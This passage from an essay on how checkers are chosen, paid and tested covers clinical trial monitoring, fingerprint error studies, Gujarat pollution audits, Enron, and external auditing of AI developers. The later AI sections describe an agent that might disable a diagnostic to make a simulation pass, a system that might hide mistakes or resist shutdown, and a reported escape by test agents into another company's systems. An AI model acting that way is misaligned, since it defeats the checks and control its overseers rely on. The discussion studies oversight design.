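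In 2013 the FDA advised sponsors to concentrate on the most critical data. *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2014) quotes the agency as saying that this was more likely to protect patients than routinely visiting every site and verifying 100% of the data. European regulators published similar advice in 2013. The 2016 revision of the international guideline, E6(R2), added a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based" approach to monitoring.

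The current version, E6(R3), applies the idea to the design of the whole trial. Sponsors should set acceptable ranges in advance where relevant, and can use central monitoring as an ordinary method alongside site visits, according to IntuitionLabs' *ICH E6(R3) risk-based monitoring requirements* (2026). The principles and the annex on standard trials took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, and a second annex, on less conventional designs, takes effect on 15 January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The FDA published E6(R3) in September 2025 as guidance that does not legally bind sponsors, according to Bieze's *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025). Health Canada (2025) set 1 April 2026 as its starting date.

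Practice has moved the same way. Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring in practice*, found that 36 of 37 British academic trials units used central monitoring. A 2026 survey by Tufts University found that 75% of large sponsors and 51% of small ones were at least partly adopting central and risk-based monitoring, according to ICON's *Where monitoring models are heading* (2026). (ICON runs trials for drug companies.)

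The FDA's advice came four years before ADAMON's results, which support a weaker claim than the FDA's. They suggest that sampling prevents lasting violations about as well as full verification, not that it protects patients better. The evidence justifies sampling routine data in low- or intermediate-risk trials, provided monitors still confirm that patients exist and have consented. Unreported adverse events are a reason to keep checking safety data more fully.

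The case for ending visits altogether rests more on cost. START's visits did find more problems, but its researchers decided the visits were not worth $2 million. Skipping the hospitals that set off no triggers is also hard to defend on TEMPER's results, unless the sponsor has better triggers than TEMPER's three trials had. ADAMON doesn't support reduced checking in high-risk trials, because it left them out. Its scheme would have given them almost as much on-site monitoring as before.

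## Forensic methods that were documented but not validated

Clinical trial sponsors can leave some data entries unchecked partly because the trial as a whole tests whether the drug works. For most of the twentieth century, nobody ran a comparable test of how accurate fingerprint examiners were. Courts had the examiners' notes, signatures and assurances that they did not make mistakes, but no measured error rate.

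### How examiners compare fingerprints

Suppose a burglar leaves a smudged, partial fingerprint on a window. Examiners call this a *latent print*, and they compare it with a *known print* that the police have taken from a suspect under controlled conditions. They usually follow a procedure called ACE-V, which has four steps:

1. **Analysis.** The examiner studies the latent print, decides whether it is clear enough to use, and marks features such as places where a ridge ends or splits.
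2. **Comparison.** The examiner puts the known print beside it and looks for the same features in the same positions.
3. **Evaluation.** The examiner decides that the prints come from the same finger (an *identification*), that they come from different fingers (an *exclusion*), or that the evidence is inconclusive.
4. **Verification.** A second examiner reviews the conclusion.

The laboratory's file might contain marked-up photographs, dated notes and both examiners' signatures. The laboratory might also be accredited, meaning that outside assessors have examined its procedures and records. A defence lawyer can use this evidence to confirm that two examiners followed the procedure, but not to find out how often two examiners who follow it identify the wrong person.

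The steps also leave so much to judgement that two examiners could follow ACE-V on the same prints and disagree. Some examiners require eight or twelve matching features before declaring an identification, while others have no fixed number. Some exclude a suspect because of a single unexplained difference, while others disregard differences if there are enough similarities.

A fixed number of matching points is easier to check, but it may not help much. British fingerprint examiners used to need 16. According to a 1996 review, once they had reached an "inner conviction" that two prints matched, they would go back to the latent print to "tease the points out". FBI scientists later found that in over 90% of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked on the latent print after seeing the known one, usually by adding some. A diagram with 16 matching points may therefore include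 points the examiner found only after deciding that the prints matched.

### Two kinds of validity

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a National Academy of Sciences report that Congress requested, concluded that ACE-V was too loosely specified to count as a validated method and did not guard against bias. More broadly, it found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty.

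The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, then set out what such a demonstration requires. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of validity:

- **Foundational validity** means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that somebody has measured and that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same answer again, and reproducible if different examiners get the same answer.
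- **Validity as applied** means that the examiner in a particular case was able to use the method reliably and actually did so.

The quarry's untested figure of 10 tonnes a load was a problem with foundational validity, whereas miscounting the lorries would have been a problem with validity as applied. Good notes can help establish validity as applied, but they can't establish foundational validity. PCAST added that accreditation, certification and professional experience can't establish it either.

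For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST called for *black-box studies*, in which researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose true origin is known and count the wrong answers. These studies don't require anyone to explain how the examiners reached their answers, so they can also be used to test an AI reviewer.

Forensic examiners had several objections to this emphasis on error rates. One was that any mistake is the examiner's, not the method's. The Justice Department acknowledged that examiners had commonly testified that ACE-V always gives the right answer if they apply it correctly. This distinction doesn't protect a defendant from mistakes, because an examiner always has to apply the method.

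Other examiners relied on their training and experience. But examiners rarely learn the right answer in casework, so they can repeat a mistake for years without knowing it. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, a figure that counted only the one mistake the FBI knew of.

A better objection is that an average error rate doesn't give the chance of error in the case before the court, since a clear print is easier to compare than a smudged one. PCAST replied that doctors report error rates for medical tests even though patients differ. The objection is a good reason to measure separate rates for clear and smudged prints, but not to leave out the rate altogether.

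Prosecutors objected more to PCAST's role. The National District Attorneys Association accused it of usurping the courts' authority to decide what evidence juries may hear, although PCAST had said that this decision belonged to judges and that it was advising only on the science. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. In a 2021 statement, the department also denied that black-box studies of the design PCAST preferred were the only way to establish error rates. The department is right in principle, because several imperfect studies can be informative together, but those studies still have to test how often examiners are wrong, and someone has to produce them.

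### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag, and the FBI searched its database for a match. An FBI examiner concluded with "100 percent certainty" that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. Two other FBI examiners and a fourth examiner appointed by the court agreed, but the Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006) reports that the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks. It released him after Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

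According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), as many as 10 points in the two prints corresponded in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. Such similarity is extraordinarily rare in prints from different people, but searching the prints of tens of millions of people raises the chance of finding an innocent person with an unusually similar print.

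After seeing Mayfield's known print, the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points he had originally marked on the latent print, which made the two prints look even more alike. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because the examiners used details in Mayfield's print to decide what was in the latent print.

Verification should have caught the error, but the colleagues who did it knew that the first examiner had declared an identification, much like a bank clerk who receives a form with the balance already filled in. The court-appointed examiner didn't work for the FBI, but was still reviewing an identification the FBI had announced.

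A 2006 experiment by the psychologist Itiel Dror and his co-authors suggests how much such knowledge can matter. They gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case five years earlier, but said the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error. Although the researchers told the examiners to ignore this, four of the five no longer called the prints a match. Five people are too few to measure how common the effect is.

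Outside experts who reviewed the Mayfield case blamed a failure to follow the ACE-V steps properly. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General agreed that the FBI should also describe those steps in more detail. The need for more detail weakens the experts' explanation, because people can always blame a mistake on someone's failure to follow a vague procedure properly.

The FBI now makes examiners finish and document their analysis of a latent print before they look at any known print. In the riskiest cases, such as those that depend on a single fingerprint, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. But if laboratories send only identifications for blind checking, the second examiner can guess what the first one decided. To prevent this, laboratories have to include exclusions and inconclusive cases too, and in 2016 PCAST knew of none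 that did.

### Hair and bite marks

Examiners also used to compare hairs under a microscope. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its scientists had matched in criminal cases, and found that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people.

The FBI and the Justice Department later reviewed what examiners had told juries about hair comparisons. Initial results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials where prosecutors used hair comparison against the defendant. That figure is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed more than the science could support, not the error rate of hair comparison. In some of those trials, the hair may well have been the defendant's. But without a known error rate, jurors had little chance of noticing the exaggeration.

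Bite-mark analysis has even less support. An examiner decides whether an injury is a human bite and then compares it with a suspect's teeth. PCAST reported that the false-positive rates in the few available studies were typically above 10%. Some of those studies probably made the task too easy, because the real biter was always among the choices. Examiners could not consistently agree even on which injuries were human bites.

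In a 2023 review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no adequate support for the three assumptions behind bite mark analysis: that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records it reliably, and that examiners can interpret the mark accurately. Using a method this unreliable raises the risk of convicting innocent people, though excluding bite marks might also make it harder to convict guilty people, as some practitioners had worried.

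### What the error studies found

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 examiners in the first large black-box study of fingerprint comparison, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). Each examiner examined about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. In 520 pairs from the pool, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 224, the researchers searched an FBI database for similar-looking prints from a different person.

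Five examiners made six false identifications between them. Wrong exclusions were much more common, occurring in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger. Examiners with long experience were not significantly more accurate than others, which is further evidence against relying on experience alone.

The six false identifications came from 3,628 comparisons, excluding inconclusive answers, which is a rate of one in 604. PCAST thought juries should hear the upper 95% confidence bound, one in 306, which allows for chance variation in the sample.

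Even a low rate matters when examiners search a database. Suppose an examiner compares a print with 20 similar candidates, none of whom left it. If the error rate is one in 604 and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false identification is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{604}\right)^{20} \approx 3.3\%$$

Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff found a much higher rate in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. Their examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or one in 24, with an upper bound of one in 18. This is surprising because the researchers had not searched a large database for similar but non-matching prints, which should have made the task easier. They thought 35 of the errors might be clerical, and without those the upper bound is one in 73. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. A clerical error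 can also send somebody to prison, although a second examiner may be more likely to notice it.

The Justice Department replied that the FBI's verification procedures would have exposed such a high rate. It also argued that if examiners err independently, their error rates should be multiplied. Two examiners who are each wrong once in 604 comparisons would then both be wrong once in about 365,000.

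But examiners often struggle with the same prints. In Ulery and colleagues' data, examiners wrongly excluded the right person in 5.3% of all same-finger pairs presented, including those with unusable latent prints. If these errors were independent, two examiners would both make one on 0.28% of pairs, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%, about three times as high. Blind verification would still catch most of these errors. It would also have caught the six false identifications, since no two examiners made the same one.

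A retest supports the same conclusion. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave some examiners the same fingerprint pairs again about seven months later. The examiners repeated none of their four false identifications and 30% of their wrong exclusions. Four cases are too few to show much about false identifications, and PCAST wanted direct tests of blind verification before anyone claimed a particular improvement from it.

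In a newer study of 156 examiners, published in 2025, Hicklin and co-authors found false identifications in 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints and wrong exclusions in 4.2% of comparisons between prints from the same source. One examiner made most of the false identifications. An average error rate can therefore be too high for a careful examiner and far too low for a careless one, so laboratories need to test each examiner as well as the method.

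### How to count inconclusive answers

The error rate also depends on what researchers do with inconclusive answers. This table shows the results for samples from different sources in the two fingerprint studies above and in a 2014 study of fired cartridge cases from the Ames Laboratory:

| | FBI fingerprint study | Miami-Dade | Ames cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 6 | 42 | 22 |
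| Inconclusive answers | 455 | 403 | 735 |
| Correct exclusions | 3,622 | 953 | 1,421 |
| Error rate, inconclusives left out | 0.17% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as acceptable | 0.15% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as errors | 11% | 32% | 35% |

Ulery and colleagues did not count inconclusive answers as errors. They pointed out that researchers know whether two prints came from the same finger, but have no objective test of whether the prints contain enough detail for an examiner to tell. When a print is too smudged to compare, an examiner is right to call the comparison inconclusive.

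Dror and the psychologist Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake if the evidence was good enough for a decision. Examiners who know they are being tested can protect their scores by calling every difficult pair inconclusive. If they then reach a conclusion on similar pairs in real cases, the study will have underestimated their error rate.

Counting every inconclusive answer as an error is too harsh, because it equates caution with accusing an innocent person. PCAST's main figures exclude inconclusive answers, which makes sense for a juror about to hear a definite identification. But studies should report all three outcomes so that examiners' reluctance to decide is visible too. Researchers also need to find out whether examiners are as cautious in ordinary work as in a test.

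### Blind tests in Houston

Most examiners take regular proficiency tests, but they usually know which cases are tests. The tests may also be too easy. The president of the leading American testing firm told a national commission in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community".

Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center prepare evidence whose origin they know and submit it as an ordinary case, so the examiners don't know they are being tested. The laboratory keeps examiners apart from the police officers who submit cases, which makes the tests easier to disguise because the examiners don't expect to discuss the case with a detective.

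In 2021, Brett Gardner and co-authors reported roughly two and a half years of fingerprint results. In 144 test cases with 376 latent prints, examiners made no false identifications, though they did make other kinds of errors. When the right person was in the database, the computer search listed that person as a candidate only 42% of the time. An ordinary proficiency test, in which examiners compare two prints they are given, would have missed this problem.

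Zero false identifications is encouraging, but the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8% even if all 376 prints had given examiners a chance to identify the wrong person. It also comes from one unusually open laboratory. Houston's blind tests of firearms examiners produced no false identifications or wrong exclusions either, but examiners called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive, so they evidently give that answer often even when they don't suspect a test.

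### Altered DNA records in Colorado

DNA analysis is well validated for samples from one person. PCAST found that scientists had measured the reliability of each step, and the chance that two people share a profile is tiny. Somebody in the laboratory is far more likely to mix up samples, contaminate them or misreport the result. An analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation falsified records.

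Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked there for 29 years and had a reputation for clearing cases quickly. Authorities accused her of altering data to hide tampering and deleting data that showed she had failed to deal with problems in her tests. According to an arrest affidavit described in KUNC's *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), she told investigators she had changed data to finish cases faster. She pleaded guilty to four charges in June 2026, including forgery and perjury, and a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison that September.

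A colleague questioned Woods's testing as early as 2014, and in 2018 the bureau temporarily took her off DNA work after she was accused of manipulating data. Colorado Politics' *Missy Woods to be sentenced Tuesday* (2026) reports that nobody told prosecutors, defence lawyers or the public. The bureau began its investigation in September 2023, after an intern noticed missing information in one of her 2018 cases. It has since found problems in 1,045 of her cases, about one in ten.

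Denver7's *A legacy of doubt* reports that her lawyer told the court the bureau explicitly required high output and that she had averaged 338 cases a year. He was asking for a shorter sentence, but her managers could at least have investigated her unusual speed.

Reviewing Woods's records may not reveal every problem. In Michael Clark's murder case, an independent laboratory retested the DNA and got results inconsistent with some of her conclusions. A court vacated his conviction in 2025, and prosecutors plan to retry him, but the bureau does not consider his case tainted. A reviewer who finds no deleted data knows only that the file looks complete, so checking the results may require a second laboratory to test the evidence.

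### Procedures that reassure

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation for untested procedures in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt structures that outsiders regard as proper because this brings legitimacy and resources, even if the structures don't improve the work. These organisations then avoid looking too closely at results. A school, for example, may check a teacher's certificates carefully but seldom inspect the lessons.

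The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book about the spread of auditing in Britain. He thought auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, partly because those systems produce documents that auditors can check. A clean report then reassures the public without showing whether the organisation does its job well.

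In forensic science, a second signature, an accreditation certificate and an easy proficiency test all made a laboratory look reliable without measuring how often it was wrong. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation had a reason not to publicise doubts about its best-known DNA analyst, because doing so would have invited challenges to years of convictions.

But the same paperwork can be useful when somebody examines it. Investigators reconstructed the Mayfield error partly from the features the first examiner had marked, and the intern in Colorado noticed a gap in the records because something should have been there. Meyer, Rowan and Power also have trouble explaining when an organisation will start testing itself. FBI scientists ran the study that disproved their own agency's old claim of infallibility. An explanation that fits both avoiding tests and running them is hard to prove wrong, and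 theirs would fit both if it were extended to say that the bureau needed new evidence to regain its legitimacy after Mayfield.

Examiners were less cynical than these theories can make them sound. PCAST thought many sincerely believed in their own accuracy, and they saw little in their work to make them doubt it. In Ulery and colleagues' 2011 study, 85% of examiners wrongly excluded someone at least once during the test, though 65% said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training.

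## Who appoints and pays the checker, and what a signature puts at risk

Many fingerprint examiners made mistakes without knowing it. Other checkers have a reason not to look hard, because the party they are checking chose and pays them. FIGG, for instance, hired the firm that reviewed its footbridge design and bargained down the price of the review.

Suppose a factory can choose between two pollution auditors. One measures the emissions and reports what she finds. The other takes no measurements, reports a figure just inside the legal limit, and charges half as much. The factory will probably pick the second, and so will others, so the honest auditor loses business even though nobody has offered a bribe.

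The usual answer is that auditors have a reputation to protect, but this only works if the readers of a report can tell a good auditor from a bad one and the client needs to be believed. Under those conditions, investors will stop believing an auditor that passes everyone, and companies will stop paying for its reports. A factory that needs a form to satisfy a regulator may not care whether anyone believes its auditor.

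### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution control board. At first, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

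Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
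- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later. These visits were called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings agreed with the back-checks.

To compare different pollutants, the researchers put each gap on a common scale:

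$$\Delta = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of back-check readings}}$$

They averaged these gaps for each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas show what the auditors had been doing. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of it:

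| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with about 56% in the back-checks. The new system closed roughly four-fifths of that gap.

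Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. So the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each change contributed, because they tested all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though this comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks are less effective if the factory still picks the auditor, because being lenient still wins business. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee without reporting more accurately.

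About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for readings far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, even when its auditor reported accurately.

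The finding about emissions is less certain than the one about reports. It depends heavily on a few very dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers argue that the high readings are genuine because those plants had a history of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four economists belong to, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found a clear fall only in water pollution.

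In 2015 Gujarat adopted much of the new system across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay them a fixed rate. Experts recheck some of the work, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But they also list audits assigned by "the project proponent" (the party being audited) among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Those details will determine how much of the Gujarat reform applies nationally.

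### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

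Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so according to the reputation argument, the firm should have been willing to lose Enron as a client. But the partners who dealt with Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, and they made most of the decisions.

After regulators began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. By then almost nothing was left of a firm that had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

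In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which moved the job of hiring a listed company's auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors. The law also bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits and punish bad ones. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the accounts, and they face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify false ones.

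PCAOB inspections resemble Gujarat's back-checks, although inspectors examine the auditor's evidence and don't usually repeat the audit. But the company's directors still choose the auditor, and the company still pays it. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. They also pointed out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so a random assignment would have to last more than a year.

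### What the signer stands to lose

A checker who is paid by the wrong person may still be careful if carelessness can be punished. A professional engineer who seals a drawing in the United States takes responsibility for it, whoever did the calculations. Daniel Duncan and Jack Gillum therefore lost their licences over the Hyatt walkway collapse, although the steel fabricator had proposed the fatal change. People hurt by a sealed design can also sue for damages. Prison is much rarer, and prosecutors brought no charges over the Hyatt collapse.

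An auditor's liability depends on who relied on the opinion. If a company sells new shares to the American public using false audited accounts, the buyers can sue the auditor, which must then prove that it investigated properly. Others who relied on the opinion may recover nothing. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender could not recover from an auditor who had only been careless, because an auditor could otherwise owe unlimited sums to people it had never heard of. That limit does not cover fraud, which can also be a crime. In 1974 a jury convicted Anthony Natelli, a partner at the firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, over a client's false earnings figures, and he was sentenced to 60 days in jail.

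The evidence on whether signing makes auditors more careful is mixed. Britain began requiring lead audit partners to sign in their own names for financial years starting from April 2008. The accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that auditors then issued more qualified opinions and that companies' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation, though fees also rose. The financial crisis began in the same period, which makes it harder to attribute these changes to signing. When the United States started publishing partners' names in 2017, Lauren Cunningham and co-authors found no clear improvement. But this was a weaker test, because American partners only had to be named and were already liable to punishment.

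### The case for good faith

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that incentives of this kind explain much of science. He looked at how people make discoveries because he was asking how to train AI systems to tell the truth when no human can check it. He gives experiments and markets part of the credit, but he is sceptical of peer review because whole fields have learned to satisfy reviewers with results that don't replicate. He thinks most good science comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for a long time and share what they find, including their failures.

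Several people who replied agreed with him, some from their own experience of research. One thought scientific hierarchies do little to stop anyone lying and depend on selecting unusually honest people. He had also watched colleagues grow less honest. They never wrote anything literally false, but they oversold results and left things out. He was made to cut lines himself, including one admitting that the team chose a chemical because it was readily available and the alternative was expensive. Another person argued that fraud must be common, since the cases that come to light are so crude and still take years to catch.

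Nobody in the discussion offered figures. The Gujarat results suggest that honesty depends a good deal on how auditors are paid and checked, since the same firms told the truth more often when both changed. But commercial auditors selling a form are very different from scientists choosing their own problems, and Hubinger could accept the result without giving up his argument. Some people also check work out of good faith. Nobody paid David Broockman and Joshua Kalla to expose LaCour's data, and Margot O'Toole had little to gain by questioning the *Cell* paper.

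Good faith is harder to rely on with an AI system. People can select honest colleagues partly because they have long experience of what honest people are like. One reply to Hubinger raised a version of this problem for philosophy, arguing that his favoured method needs an AI system that is already well aligned and good at philosophy, and that nobody has one to start from.

### An AI system has no licence to lose

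When an accountant signs accounts that an AI system prepared, it is the accountant who can be sued or struck off. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) uses the term *accountability asymmetry* for this situation, where the consequences fall on the people and companies around the system and not on the part that chose the action.

His example is an AI agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist tempted to do the same knows it could end her career, which may stop her. The agent has no career to protect when it chooses, though engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards.

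One objection is that the law holds the manufacturer and the operator responsible for autopilots and medical devices, not the devices themselves, and that this seems to work. DeBardeleben largely accepts this, but he points out that a lawsuit comes after the harm. Liability helps prevent harm only if it makes the company build in controls such as separation of duties, under which the process proposing an action can't be its only approver and auditor. He also considers giving AI systems something to lose, but warns that a system that wanted to keep running might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

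He slightly overstates the contrast. If developers penalise a model for cheating during training, the penalty does influence the model before it next acts. It remains uncertain whether the model learns not to cheat or only to avoid getting caught. His argument is also purely conceptual, with no measurements of how well deterrence works on humans.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Someone would then have something to lose again. But this might also recreate the Hyatt problem, since a person who must approve hundreds of an agent's decisions a day will sign work he hasn't checked.

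### Who audits the AI developers

If liability falls on developers, outsiders need some way to check what developers say about their systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026:

| Level | Access | Who audits | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a system, with some internal information | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
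| 2 | Internal documents, training log samples, staff interviews | Accredited organisations | $1 million or more | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | All models, and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors over years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring, wide collusion |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

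They recommended level 1 for all leading AI developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They thought level 3 was very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible. They called the cost estimates highly uncertain.

They insist on a payer other than the developer only from level 3 upward. They discuss insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they would lose little by ignoring harms that their policies exclude.

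AI developers agreed to outside auditors later in 2026, before this debate was settled. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies and other leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors.

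Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Much the same concern led Congress to ban auditors from most consulting for their audit clients. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

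On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the nonprofit METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

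OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR has better terms at Anthropic than most auditors in Gujarat had. It can publish bad news without permission, and its objections to redactions are public. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues warn that this gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that outsiders can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

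Random assignment would remove the developer's choice, but it needs a pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the most advanced AI systems, at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Back-checks would be even harder. An engineering college could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, whereas a second team checking METR's conclusions would need Anthropic to grant it the same access METR had.

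## Whether forging a record costs more than honest work

Under Gujarat's old system, pollution auditors were usually paid less for an audit than it cost to do properly, so they could make more money by inventing readings than by taking them. The *forging cost* is the cost of producing a false record that passes the checks, excluding any penalty, and for these auditors it was close to zero.

### When forging pays

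Suppose a client pays a laboratory a reward $R$ for a test report. Doing the test costs the laboratory $h$, and forging the report costs $f$. The client detects a forgery with probability $q$, in which case the laboratory loses the reward and also pays a penalty $S$. Honest work earns $R-h$, while forging earns $(1-q)R - qS - f$ on average. Forging therefore pays better when

$$f + q(R+S) < h$$

Say the test costs £100, the reward is £150 and the penalty is £400. The table shows how often the client has to detect forgeries to make them unprofitable. The last column is for a laboratory that would earn nothing unless it forged the record, perhaps because the drug would fail the test.

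| Forging cost | Penalty | Detection needed if honest work is possible | Detection needed if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £400 | 11% | 20% |
| £1 | £400 | 18% | 27% |
| £1 | None | 66% | 99% |

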